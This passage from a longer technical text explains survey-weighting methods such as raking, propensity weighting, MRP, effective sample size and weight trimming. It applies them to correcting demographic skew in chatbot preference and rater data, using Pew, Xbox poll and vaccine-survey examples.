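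Calibration is also useful when the developer has deliberately recruited too many people from some group. As Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) explain in *Methodology*, Pew did this in the February 2026 survey behind the usage rates. It selected every non-Hispanic Asian adult on its panel to get more precise figures for a small group, then weighted them back to their correct share. Each panelist starts with a weight based on their chance of being recruited. Pew calibrates these weights to population figures, adjusts them for the unequal chances of invitation, and calibrates again among those who answered. Finally, it trims the weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles. Trimming makes the match to the population slightly worse, but it limits the precision lost to a few very large weights.

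Even a survey that starts with a random sample of addresses needs this much adjustment. In the May survey, 12% of those approached answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those invited onto the panel joined, 40% of those who joined were still active, and 90% of the panelists sampled completed the survey. Multiplying these rates gives a cumulative response rate of about 3%.

### Propensity weighting against a reference survey

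If a developer wants to weight on many attributes at once, including attitudes that no census covers, it can compare its data with a reference survey. This is a survey of the target population, ideally a probability sample, meaning one drawn at random from a list that covers the population. Raters have to answer the same questions as the people in the survey. The developer then puts both groups in one file and trains a model to predict from the answers which group each person came from. Each rater's weight is

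P(from the reference survey | x) / P(from the data | x)

If the model is accurate, this ratio equals p(x)/q(x) times a constant that depends only on the sizes of the two groups. A rater whose attributes are common among survey respondents but rare among raters gets a high weight. The developer doesn't need to estimate p(x) and q(x) separately, which would be infeasible with twenty attributes.

Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, made this prediction with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. It can pick up combinations of attributes that nobody thought to specify, but a model that separates the two groups too well produces extreme weights. Mercer and colleagues also tested matching, which draws a random sample from the reference file, finds the most similar available respondent for each person in that sample,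 and discards the rest. In their test with 8,000 respondents, matching discarded 6,500, so it suits a developer who has far more raters than needed.

Neither method guarantees that the weighted data will match the population exactly on any one attribute. Survey researchers therefore often rake afterwards.

### MRP for small groups

Multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP) is designed for data with too few people in most strata. It begins with a table of how many members of the population are in each stratum. The analyst then fits a model that predicts each person's judgment from their attributes. In a simple version,

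P(prefers A) = σ(α + a_age + a_education + a_region)

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry model, α is a general level, and each a is an adjustment for the person's group. The model yields an estimate for every stratum, including empty ones. The last step averages these estimates, weighting each by the stratum's share of the population.

The model is multilevel because it assumes that the adjustments for all age groups, say, come from one bell-shaped distribution, whose width it estimates from the data. This pulls the estimates for small groups towards the average. *Introduction to Mister P* gives the example of a survey with only ten Hispanic respondents, none of whom supports some policy. An ordinary regression would estimate that no Hispanic people support it, whereas a multilevel model would estimate that their support is below average but above zero.

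A simplified calculation shows how the pull toward the overall average depends on a group's size. Suppose groups typically differ from the overall average of 50% by about ten percentage points, and 20% of the raters in one group prefer A. If the group has five raters, its own result gets one sixth of the weight and the overall average gets five sixths, so the estimate is 45%. If it has 100 raters, its own result gets four fifths of the weight, and the estimate is 26%. An analyst can improve the estimates for small groups by adding facts about them, such as how a state voted, to the model.

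MRP works best for a few important questions, such as what share of adults would prefer one chatbot to another, because it needs a separate model for each question. It produces estimates rather than a weight for each person, so it is more convenient for evaluation than for training, where a developer needs a weight for every comparison.

### Which attributes to use

An attribute is worth weighting on if it predicts both who is in the data and how they judge. The reason is simple algebra. Because the weights average 1 across the people in the data,

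weighted average of y − unweighted average of y = covariance of w and y

If an attribute affects who appears in the data but is unrelated to their judgments, the covariance is zero, so weighting on it leaves the average unchanged and only reduces precision. If an attribute affects judgments but everyone is equally likely to appear, all the weights are 1 and weighting has no effect.

Mercer and colleagues tested how much the choice of attributes matters compared with the choice of method. They used more than 30,000 interviews from three opt-in panels, whose members signed themselves up to answer surveys online. They compared the results with 24 figures from high-quality government surveys, on subjects from voting to food allergies. Before weighting, the results were off by 8.4 percentage points on average. Weighting on age, sex, education, race and region reduced this error only to about 7.6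 points. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity removed another 1.4 points on average, and the best combination of attributes and method lowered the error to 6.0. No complicated method improved on raking by more than 0.3 points.

The political attributes helped most on political subjects. Before weighting, the error on questions such as whether people had voted was 22.3 points. Weighting on demographics alone removed 2.9 points, and weighting on both demographics and the political attributes removed 11.7. Adding the political attributes made the results on personal finances slightly worse. It also lowered measured support for the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, from 51% to 46%.

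*The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* (2018), a blog post replying to the study by Mercer and colleagues, agrees with most of it but defends complicated methods, particularly MRP, arguing that they let an analyst adjust for more variables. The two positions are compatible because Mercer and colleagues gave every method the same variables and didn't test MRP.

The right attributes to weight by depend on where the AI data come from. Party hardly affects who uses chatbots in the United States, so weighting chatbot logs by party would probably change little. A developer who hires raters from an opt-in panel has more reason to weight by party, because Pew found that such panels contained too many Democrats. Age, education and income are sensible choices in both cases, and so is gender if the data come mainly from daily users.

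The most useful attributes for weighting may be attitudes towards AI, such as trust in chatbots' answers. A developer could ask its own raters Pew's questions about AI, word for word, and weight the raters so that their answers match the public's. It should ask before the raters see any responses, so that an annoying response can't change the attitudes they report. Although chatbot use is the best predictor of who is in chatbot logs, it can't be used to weight them, because the logs contain no non-users to weight up.

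### When the census lacks an attribute

The American census doesn't cover religion, party or trust in AI, but raking can use totals from another reliable source. For its May 2026 survey, Pew took totals for age, education and race from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and for volunteering from another government survey. It took party, religion and frequency of internet use from its own reference survey, and the 2024 vote from the official results.

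Post-stratification on full strata, propensity weighting and MRP require data on how the missing attribute combines with the others, not just separate totals. Mercer and colleagues solved this by building what they call a synthetic population. They combined the records of several surveys in one file. Some questions, such as age and sex, had answers for everyone, but others, such as religion, were blank for people whose survey hadn't asked them. They then used a statistical model to fill in the blanks with likely values based on the answers people did give, repeating this until the values settled. Finally, they kept only the people from the American Community Survey, who now each had a real age and education and a plausible party and religion.

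The synthetic records are only as accurate as the surveys and model used to produce them. For example, if the model doesn't capture that religious older people are unusually wary of AI, weights built from the synthetic population won't reflect it either. Attributes such as party also change over time, so a reference survey can go out of date faster than a census. Before using such an attribute, a developer should check that the weighted results don't change much with another plausible set of totals.

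### The Xbox election polls

*Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) is the best-known success with a very unrepresentative sample. It used 750,148 interviews about voting intentions, collected from 345,858 users of Microsoft's Xbox games console in the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, but Barack Obama won with 52% of the two-party vote.

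Wang and colleagues used MRP with eight attributes: sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. These define 176,256 strata, so there were only about two respondents per stratum. Government surveys don't record party, so they took the size of each stratum from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008. They didn't use the 2012 exit polls because those would not have been available before the election.

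On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Obama's support was off by 0.6 percentage points. Across the 50 states and the District of Columbia, the median error was 1.8 points. Women aged 65 and over must have been rare on the Xbox, yet the estimate of their support was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll. Across groups defined by two attributes, such as age and sex, the median difference from the exit poll was 2.4 points, with the largest differences in small groups such as liberal Republicans.

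Sample size alone can't explain why the Xbox estimates were accurate. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* received over two million replies to its election poll and wrongly predicted a landslide for Alf Landon. Size did help, because although women made up only 7% of the Xbox sample, that was still roughly 24,000 people from whom the model could estimate women's votes. More important, the researchers knew each person's party and previous vote. These predict a person's next vote so well that owning an Xbox probably adds little information. The researchers also asked for these attributes before the first poll, so that people who changed their minds about the candidates could not adjust their stated party to match.

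A chatbot developer can collect data from as many people as the Xbox study did, but it has no attribute that predicts a preference between two answers as well as a past vote predicts the next one. It also never gets an election result to check its estimates against. The Xbox study shows that a badly skewed sample can be enough when the attributes are very good, but that is no reason to expect the same accuracy from age and gender alone. The Xbox study's approach has worked more than once. Konitzer, Corbett-Davies and Rothschild (2017), in *Non-Representative Surveys*, used it with a panel of mobile phone users in the 2016 election and report that a single adjusted poll was at least as accurate as averages of public polls, at a small fraction of the cost.

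When opinion is tracked over time, a change in who responds can look like a change in what people think. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted the Xbox data for party and found that much of the apparent movement in the polls came from changes in how readily Democrats and Republicans responded, while actual opinions moved little. Approval in a chatbot's feedback logs could rise or fall for the same reason, so a developer who compares approval before and after an update should compute separate weights for each period.

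## What weighting costs in precision

Weighting moves an average closer to the population's, but it makes the average noisier because more of the result depends on a few people. If one rater has a weight of 40, a careless click by that rater counts as much as forty clicks by a rater with a weight of 1. Statisticians express this loss of precision as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted observations that would give the same precision as the weighted data.

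### Effective sample size and the design effect

Suppose n people each give one judgment y, and the judgments are independent and have the same variance σ². In the weighted average, each judgment counts for a share w/Σw of the total. The variance of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their variances, so

variance of the weighted average = σ² · Σw² / (Σw)²

A plain average of m judgments has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size, in a formula the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965:

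n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

The design effect is n / n_eff, the factor by which unequal weights multiply the variance. When everyone in a group has the same weight p/q, the group's population share divided by its share of the data, the design effect simplifies to Σ p²/q. For the four age groups of American chatbot users, that is

0.202²/0.272 + 0.336²/0.420 + 0.233²/0.200 + 0.229²/0.108 = 0.15 + 0.27 + 0.27 + 0.49 = 1.18

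After weighting, 10,000 comparisons, one from each user, give about as much precision as 8,500 unweighted ones. The standard error grows by only 8%, a small loss of precision for correcting the age skew. Based on usage rates from Pew Research Center, the loss is larger if the data come from heavier users. It is very large in a severe hypothetical case where people 65 and over are 23% of adults but only 0.5% of the data.

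| Who leaves the data | Weight for people 65 and over | Design effect | What 10,000 comparisons are worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone who uses chatbots | 2.1 | 1.18 | 8,500 |
| Daily users | 3.4 | 1.46 | 6,900 |
| People who use them several times a day | 4.0 | 1.58 | 6,300 |
| Severe case | 46 | 11.2 | 900 |

In the severe case, older people's weight is 0.23/0.005 = 46 and everyone else's is 0.77/0.995 = 0.77. The design effect is 0.23²/0.005 + 0.77²/0.995 = 10.58 + 0.60, so almost all of it comes from the 50 older people among the 10,000. Collecting more data from younger people would hardly help, because even an unlimited amount could not raise the effective sample size above 50/0.23², or about 945. Adding 50 more older people would raise it to about 1,700.

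Real surveys about AI have been this unbalanced. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) examined seven rounds of Global Dialogues, an online survey of attitudes to AI with about 1,075 respondents per round from some 60 countries. Weighting by country, gender and age gave an average design effect of 3.04 and an effective sample size of 189, which also accounts for respondents who didn't match any group in the population statistics. Weighting by country and by urban or rural residence gave a design effect of 11.41, about the same as in the severe case, and an effective sample size of 96, mainly because online surveys reach few rural people.

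Hadfield and Konya also point out that having too few people from a group reduces precision much more than having too many. If a group is 20% of the population but 38% of the data, the design effect is 1.14. If it is 2% of the data, which is just as far off in percentage points, the design effect is 2.65. A developer who is unsure how many older people to recruit should therefore risk recruiting too many rather than too few.

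### When the formula misleads

Kish's formula can overstate the loss of precision when a survey deliberately uses unequal chances of selection. In *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, Zipf and Valliant (2025) drew 50 mental health organisations with chances proportional to their number of beds, in order to estimate total spending. Kish's formula gave a design effect of 6.3, which would make the sample much less precise than a simple random one. A formula that accounts for the higher spending of organisations with more beds gave 0.71, which means the sample was more precise than a simple random one.

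With chatbot data, the formula is more likely to be too optimistic, because it treats every comparison as independent, and comparisons by the same person tend to resemble each other. Zipf and Valliant give the extra factor as 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of comparisons per person and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If 1,000 people make ten comparisons each and ρ is 0.1, the factor is 1.9. Combined with the age weights, it reduces the effective sample size from 10,000 comparisons to about 4,500, or to about 470 in the severe case.

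A group that is missing entirely doesn't lower the effective sample size. If the data included no one over 65, nobody would have a weight of 46, and the formula would give a reassuringly high number even though the dataset had a worse problem.

The formula also counts only random error. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) uses a bias-adjusted version, which is the size of a simple random sample with the same total error, including bias. This gives a better idea of how useful skewed data are, but computing it requires the true population value, which a chatbot developer almost never knows.

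### Trimming large weights

The usual remedy for very large weights is trimming, or capping them. Developers also do this in model training, where they usually call it clipping. Potter and Zheng, in *Methods and Issues in Trimming Extreme Weights in Sample Surveys*, note that extreme weights can come from the original sampling plan, adjustments for nonresponse, or post-stratification. NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, warns that extreme weights do the most damage when the people who carry them are unusual. An 80-year-old who tests chatbots for fun is an example.

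Statisticians cap weights in several ways, the simplest being a fixed number. *Health Estimate Differences Between Six Independent Web Surveys* (2023) weighted by region, size of municipality, age, gender and education, and capped the weights at 10. Others use a multiple of the median weight, or a percentile. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) raises weights below the 1st percentile to that percentile and lowers those above the 99th to the 99th, as Pew does. Percentiles are risky when the missing group is a tiny share of the data. In the severe case, 99.5% of the data have a weight of 0.77, so the 99th percentile is also 0.77, and trimming there would cancel the weighting.

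A developer also has to decide where the removed weight goes. Multiplying all the trimmed weights by a common factor restores their total but spreads the removed weight over everyone, most of whom are younger. If older people's weights differ because of other attributes, the developer can instead move the weight trimmed from the largest of them to other older people, which preserves the balance by age. This doesn't help in the severe case, where all the older people have the same weight.

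### Bias against noise in the severe case

Trimming brings back some of the bias that weighting removed. Whether trimming is worthwhile depends on the amount of data. Suppose that in the severe case 40% of people 65 and over favour response A, and 60% of everyone else do. The true share among all adults is 0.23 × 40% + 0.77 × 60% = 55.4%.

With 1,000 comparisons from 1,000 people, five come from older people. Without weights, the expected result is 59.9%, which is 4.5 percentage points too high. With full weights the bias is zero, but each older person holds 4.6% of the total weight, so one person's change of mind moves the result by 4.6 points. With a cap of 10, older people's share of the weight is

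(5 × 10) / (5 × 10 + 995 × 0.774) = 50/820 = 6.1%

The expected result is then 0.061 × 40% + 0.939 × 60% = 58.8%, which is 3.4 points too high.

Each judgment has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 in both groups. If older people have a share s of the weight, the sampling error is

√( 0.24 · [ s²/5 + (1 − s)²/995 ] )

For s = 0.061, this is 2.0 points. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared sampling error, here √(3.4² + 2.0²) = 3.9. Using ten times as much data divides the sampling error by √10 but leaves the bias unchanged.

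| Weights | Bias | Sampling error, 1,000 comparisons | Total error, 1,000 | Sampling error, 10,000 comparisons | Total error, 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Capped at 10 | 3.4 | 2.0 | **3.9** | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Full | 0 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 1.6 | **1.6** |

With 1,000 comparisons, capping the weights at 10 works best, and full weights are worse than no weights. Full weights become better than no weights at about 1,200 comparisons and better than capped weights at about 2,000. By the bias-adjusted measure, 10,000 unweighted comparisons are equivalent to about 120 random ones, compared with 210 with capped weights and 900 with full weights.

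A cap of 10 is too low to minimise total error. At 1,000 comparisons, a cap of about 18 gives the lowest total error, 3.7 points. At 10,000, the best cap is about 40, which barely differs from using full weights. *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting* (2018) proposes a similar way to choose the cutoff, by minimising an estimate of the total squared error, but it discards records beyond the cutoff instead of capping their weights. It warns that the bias from trimming can matter even in large samples. In the severe case, for example, with 10,000 comparisons and a cap of 10, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 57.6% to 60.0% and miss the true figure of 55.4%.

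These calculations assume that the two groups differ by 20 points, which nobody could learn from five older people. If only 20% of older people favoured A, full weights would be more accurate even with 1,000 comparisons, with an error of 4.3 points, compared with 7.0 for capped weights. If the groups agreed, any weighting would only add noise. A developer therefore needs a plausible estimate of the gap from another source, such as earlier studies or a small separate sample of older people, and should check whether the choice of cap changes the conclusion.

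### More attributes, fewer people in each cell

Weighting on more attributes can remove more bias, but it divides the same people into smaller cells. Suppose the developer splits the 50 older people in the larger dataset by sex, two levels of education and four regions. That makes 16 cells with about three people each. If the cells are equally large in the population, each person in a cell of nine gets a weight of 16, while a person alone in a cell gets a weight of 144.

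Weighting on an attribute is worth the loss of precision only if the attribute predicts both who is in the data and how they judge. For attributes that do, *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data* (2021) proposes matching each attribute's own totals first, then matching combinations of attributes as closely as is feasible, while keeping the weights as even as possible.

A developer can also limit the design effect in advance. In *balance*, Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023) describe a free software package from Meta that uses a penalised regression to predict who is in the data. The penalty shrinks the influence of attributes that predict little. The user can set a maximum design effect, such as 2. The package then tries ten penalties that keep the design effect within that limit and picks the one that best matches the data to the population.

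MRP smooths the groups' estimates instead of the weights. In the severe case, this closely resembles trimming. The cap of 10 gives the same average as keeping older people's full 23% share but moving their estimate 73% of the way towards younger people's. Unlike a cap, a multilevel model moves the estimate less when there is more data. If groups typically differ by about 20 points, a simple version would move it 55% of the way with five older people and 11% with fifty. The total errors would be 3.7 and 1.6 points, about as low as the best caps achieve. The model needs several groups, or results from earlier questions, to estimate how much groups typically differ. With only two age groups and one question, the analyst would have to assume that figure.

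### Checks to run before using the weights

The easiest check is to scale the weights to average 1, then look at the largest weight, the share of people with weights above 2 or below 0.5, and the share of the total weight held by the 1% of people with the largest weights. If a few people hold much of the total weight, Sarig and colleagues suggest merging categories, dropping attributes or trimming the weights.

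The effective sample size needs checking for each group as well as overall. In the severe case with 10,000 comparisons, the overall effective sample size of 900 is enough for a rough estimate of what adults prefer. But for older people it is only 50, so the 95% margin of error on their preference is about 14 points. That is too wide to tell whether most of them prefer A or B when the true split is 40% to 60%.

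Next comes balance, meaning how closely the weighted data match the population. The standard measure for each attribute is

| weighted average in the data − population average | / standard deviation in the population

Analysts commonly treat values below 0.1 as negligible. For the share of people 65 and over in the severe case, the value is 0.53 without weights and 0.40 with weights capped at 10. Trimming can therefore lower the total error while leaving the data clearly unrepresentative. Full weights bring the value to zero, but only because they were built to match age, so checking attributes and combinations not used in the weighting is more informative.

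Sarig and colleagues demonstrate these checks on simulated data, where the right answer is known. Their 1,000 respondents had an average happiness score of 48.6, compared with 56.3 in the population. Weighting by gender, age and income raised the average to 53.4 and reduced the effective sample size to 527. The largest weight was 11.65. Losing nearly half the effective sample size was worthwhile, since the error fell from 7.7 points to 2.9. But the 95% confidence interval after weighting, 52.2 to 54.6, still did not include the population average. The balance check showed a sign of this remaining error, since the value for income was still 0.24.

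That kind of interval also treats the weights as fixed, even though the developer estimated them. The bootstrap better reflects the uncertainty in those estimates. It draws many random samples of people from the data, with replacement, recomputes the weights and the result each time, and measures how much the results vary.

The R-indicator, a common survey measure, is unsuitable for chatbot data. *weightflow* (2026), which describes a weighting package, recommends using it alongside the design effect. The R-indicator equals 1 − 2S, where S is the standard deviation of people's chances of responding, and values near 1 are good. If every American chatbot user left data, the differences in use by age would give an R-indicator of 0.67. If a random 1% of them did, S would be a hundred times smaller and the R-indicator would be 0.997, even though the age skew and the weights would be the same.

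### When the gap is too wide to weight away

*proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) turns such checks into a decision procedure. The framework, which Meta uses, tests whether a cheap measurement, such as a model's score, can replace an expensive one, such as an expert's judgment. Before comparing the two, it checks whether the people or items with expert judgments represent the population. It assesses their balance, how much of the population they cover, the effective sample size, how extreme the weights are, and whether weighting brings the sample closer to the population.

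If the data are already balanced, with values below 0.1, the analyst uses no weights. If there is a gap and weighting can close it, the analyst applies the weights in every later step. If the effective sample size is too low or weighting fails to close the gap, the framework marks the results as unreliable for the whole population.

Darmon and colleagues describe a case of the last kind, with figures altered somewhat for confidentiality. Meta wanted to know how common scams were among more than a million accounts on a messaging platform. Experts had judged about 42,000 of them, mostly from a queue of flagged content. In the expert-labelled data 31.9% were scams, and weighting lowered this to 3.0%, which Darmon and colleagues call the best available estimate rather than the true rate. Meta also tested three cheaper measures, a scaled-up human review and two language models, against the experts'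 judgments. For the human review, the data passed the balance check but failed on effective sample size, because the labelled accounts were concentrated in a small part of the population. After weighting, the three measures caught only 17% to 32% of scams, and Meta rejected all of them.

The framework sets no universal minimum for the effective sample size, and a sensible minimum depends on the decision. A margin of error of plus or minus three percentage points requires about 1,070 equally weighted judgments. At the severe case's design effect of 11.2, that takes about 12,000 comparisons, each from a different person. The framework offers four fallbacks for a developer who can't collect that many: collect more labels from the thinly covered groups, narrow the population it makes claims about, report a range of results under different assumptions about the people it missed, or report results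 only for the groups the data represent well. For a chatbot meant to serve all adults, only collecting more labels from the thinly covered groups supplies the missing judgments.

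## What weighting cannot correct

Weighting changes how much each person in the data counts, but it doesn't add judgments from people outside the data. When a developer gives older chatbot users a weight of 2.1, those users stand in for older people who never use chatbots, which works only if the two groups judge responses alike.

Suppose 70% of chatbot users aged 65 and over like a certain style of response, and 40% of non-users of the same age would like it if someone showed it to them. In Pew's 2026 survey, 77% of people that age were non-users, so the true share is

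0.23 × 70% + 0.77 × 40% = 47%

The weighted data still give 70% for this age group. Every older person in the data gets the same weight, so raising it makes the figure of 70% count for more without changing it. This is selection on unobserved traits: users and non-users of the same age differ in something the developer didn't record. If u is the share of a group who are users,

error for the group = (1 − u) × (users' average − non-users' average)

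and the error for the whole population is the average of these, weighted by each group's population share.

Even a modest difference between users and non-users matters when non-users are half the population. In the earlier example of American chatbot users, weighting by age lowered the share who prefer response A from 57% to 53%. If that share were ten percentage points lower among non-users in every age group, the true figure would be 48%. Weighting by age would then remove only four of the nine points of error, and the developer would still wrongly choose A.

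Weighting can also increase the error. Suppose half of people under 65 like the response style, whether or not they use chatbots, while 70% of older users and 40% of older non-users like it, as before. The true share among all adults is 49%. Unweighted data give 52% and age-weighted data give 55%, because the weights increase the influence of older users, whose opinions differ from those of older non-users.

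### Why non-users may judge differently

The reasons people give for avoiding chatbots suggest that they would judge responses differently from users. Gottfried and colleagues found that 76% of non-users cited distrust of the answers' accuracy as a major or minor reason, and 79% cited concern about their personal information. People who distrust chatbots may want sources and dislike a confident tone, while those worried about privacy may dislike being asked about their health or family before getting an answer.

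Other reasons for not using chatbots are harder to connect to a preference for certain answers. A person who doesn't know how to use a chatbot may like the same answers as everyone else. People with no interest in chatbots might prefer short answers or have no settled preference. Pew didn't ask non-users to compare responses, so its survey doesn't show how much their preferences differ from users' preferences, or in what direction.

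### Groups with nobody in the data

In the example above, the older people in the data don't represent their age group. Missing overlap is a different problem, in which some kind of person has no chance of appearing in the data. For example, an online rating platform has no raters without internet access. Mercer and colleagues noted in 2018 that opt-in panels left out the more than 10% of Americans who were then offline.

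A developer can detect missing overlap by comparing the data with population statistics, provided both record the relevant attribute. For example, the comparison reveals a gap if 4% of adults are over 80 but no raters are. It cannot reveal selection on unobserved traits, but recording more attributes can help. Once a developer adds chatbot use to the attributes, older non-users appear as an empty stratum in the chatbot's logs.

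Weighting cannot correct for a stratum with no one in the data, because there are no records to weight. Merging it with a similar stratum or using multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) produces an estimate, but that estimate rests entirely on an assumption about the missing people. The assumption may be reasonable for people over 80, because the data include people slightly younger. It is much weaker for non-users, because the logs contain no non-users at all.

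### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of any sample average is the product of three factors:

average in the data − average in the population = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The last factor, σ, is the standard deviation of the judgments in the population. It is zero if everyone agrees. For a choice between two responses, it is largest when people are evenly split. The middle factor depends on f, the share of the population in the data, and falls to zero when everyone is included. The first factor, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the data and giving a particular judgment. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. It is positive if people who like a response are more likely than others to be in the data.

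The identity is exact because it only rearranges the definitions of the two averages, but it assumes that people report their judgments truthfully. Suppose every chatbot user aged 65 and over in the United States rated the response style in the example. Then f is 0.23, σ is 0.50 and ρ is 0.25, and the product is the same error of 23 percentage points. That is the typical error of a simple random sample of about five older people, so judgments from some 14 million older users would be about as accurate as judgments from that sample.

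If only a random 1% of those users left ratings, the error would still be 23 points, but ρ would be 0.02. A small correlation can therefore cause a large error when the data cover a small part of the population. Meng illustrates this with the 2016 US presidential election. If voters were evenly split, and 0.95% of Donald Trump's supporters answered polls compared with 1.05% of everyone else, ρ would be −0.005, about what Meng estimated from a large election survey. Polls would collect about 2.3 million answers and put Trump's support at 47.5%. The margin of error, calculated the usual way, would be less than a tenth of a point, but the polls would be only about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people.

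In a random sample, ρ is typically no larger than about 1/√N, where N is the size of the population, which is small enough to offset covering only a tiny share of a large population. Without random selection, ρ can be much larger. As Meng points out, collecting more data in the same way then narrows the confidence interval around the wrong answer.

For weighted data, the identity becomes

error = ρ_w × √((1 − f + CV²) / f) × σ

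Here CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, and ρ_w is the correlation between the judgments and the weights, where people outside the data have a weight of zero. Uneven weights increase the middle factor, so weighting reduces the error only if it lowers the correlation by more than enough to offset that increase. The age weights of American chatbot users had a design effect of 1.18, so the correlation has to fall by at least 8% when the data cover a small share of the population.

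A developer can't calculate ρ from its own data alone, because that data covers only the people who were included. It also needs an outside figure for the whole population.

### Large surveys that misjudged vaccination

Researchers can rarely measure ρ, but they could for COVID-19 vaccination because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three surveys with the CDC's count of adults who had received a first dose.

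| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4 points |

The Facebook survey had a design effect of about 1.4 to 1.5, so by Kish's formula each week's responses were equivalent to roughly 170,000 equally weighted ones. When Bradley and colleagues included the bias, the effective sample size in April 2021 fell below 10. The CDC's count also had errors, so they tested how their results would change if it were off by 5% or 10%.

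Poor weighting explains part of the failure. The Facebook survey didn't weight by education or race, and people without a college degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 points. But the Household Pulse weighted by both, along with age, sex and state, and was still badly wrong. Its respondents must have differed from other people of the same age, race and education. Bradley and colleagues suggest political party and rural residence as possible reasons, since neither large survey weighted by them.

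Recruitment affected accuracy more than the choice of weights did. Ipsos recruits its panel from a list of postal addresses and gives tablets and internet access to members who have none. When Bradley and colleagues weighted one wave of the Axios-Ipsos data only by age and gender, as a stand-in for the Facebook survey's weights, the resulting estimate of vaccination was 2 points too high, compared with 11 points for the Facebook survey. Dropping the 21 panel members who had been offline, about 2% of that wave, raised the Axios-Ipsos estimate by half a point, so including them explains little of the gap between the surveys.

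The Facebook survey's researchers replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that the data defect correlation leaves out sources of survey error other than sampling bias, and doesn't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends, which was one of their aims. A constant bias would not distort a trend, but this bias grew over the spring, so both large surveys also overestimated how fast vaccination was rising. Bradley and colleagues note that the bias could grow even if the same kinds of people kept responding. Once most adults were eligible, vaccination depended more on personal choice, so it may have become more closely related to willingness to answer a survey.

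Studies in other countries found similar errors. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that the weighted Facebook survey, with a median of 25,000 responses, overestimated first-dose vaccination by an average of 37 percentage points. A designed survey with 2,700 responses overestimated it by 14 points. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 vaccination surveys differed significantly from the benchmark, and most of those 29 overestimated uptake. The median error was 9.8 points.

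### How much bias weighting removes

Vaccination was an unusually divisive subject, so Mercer and colleagues' test of opt-in samples gives a better idea of typical performance. Even the best combination of method and attributes removed only about 30% of the bias, and larger samples barely reduced it. With raking on demographic and political attributes, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 people cut the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average bias stayed at 6.3 points. Two earlier studies that Mercer and colleagues cite found that demographic weighting often reduced bias only slightly and sometimes increased it.

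Google (2019) compared its own survey product with Pew's samples. The overall errors were similar, but weighting reduced them by 24% for Pew's samples and only 10% for Google's. A developer therefore can't assume that weighting that worked on one platform's data will work as well on another's.

A more recent test suggests that the problem persists even in matched samples. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, examined 60,000 respondents to a 2024 US election study, whom the pollster had matched to the adult population on attributes such as gender and race. State estimates of Trump's vote share were typically off by 13 points, and by 12 points among respondents whom records confirmed as voters. Sample size made almost no difference to accuracy. The 4,222 respondents in Texas gave an estimate of Trump's vote only as accurate as 19 randomly chosen people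 would have given, and the 88 in Wyoming gave one as accurate as 17 would have.

The Xbox polls did better because their results could be adjusted for party and past vote. When chatbot data lacks attributes like those, the tests of opt-in panels are a better guide to how well weighting will work. Even those tests may overstate it, because an opt-in panel includes some people of most kinds, while a chatbot's logs include no non-users.

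### Do demographics explain enough to matter?

Several studies of text labelling suggest that demographic weights would have little effect because demographics explain little of the variation in people's judgments. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) analysed judgments of whether tweets were sexist. Raters' gender, age, ethnicity, education and region accounted for about 8% of the variance, far less than the content of the tweet.

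In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tried to predict how 5,002 individual raters would judge toxic comments. Their baseline model learned from each rater's past judgments. Adding a component for the rater's age group, gender, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve its predictions. A version that assigned raters to groups at random did about as well.

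*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with a larger language model and five tasks, including judging politeness and the safety of chatbot conversations. Telling the model a rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions, but mainly for raters with a unique combination of attributes, whom the model could recognise as individuals. For raters it hadn't seen in training, the attributes added almost nothing. As Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) instead found that demographics improved predictions more than individual identities did.

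These studies measure how well demographics predict one person's judgment, but weighting only requires them to predict a group's average. An attribute that predicts individual judgments poorly can still matter for averages. If two equally large groups favour A at rates that differ by d and average 50%, group membership explains d² of the variance. With rates of 60% and 40%, it therefore explains only 4%. But if the first group supplies 90% of the data, measured support for A is 58% instead of 50%. Similarly, in the example of older people, chatbot use explains about 6% of the variance in their judgments but causes an error of 23 points.

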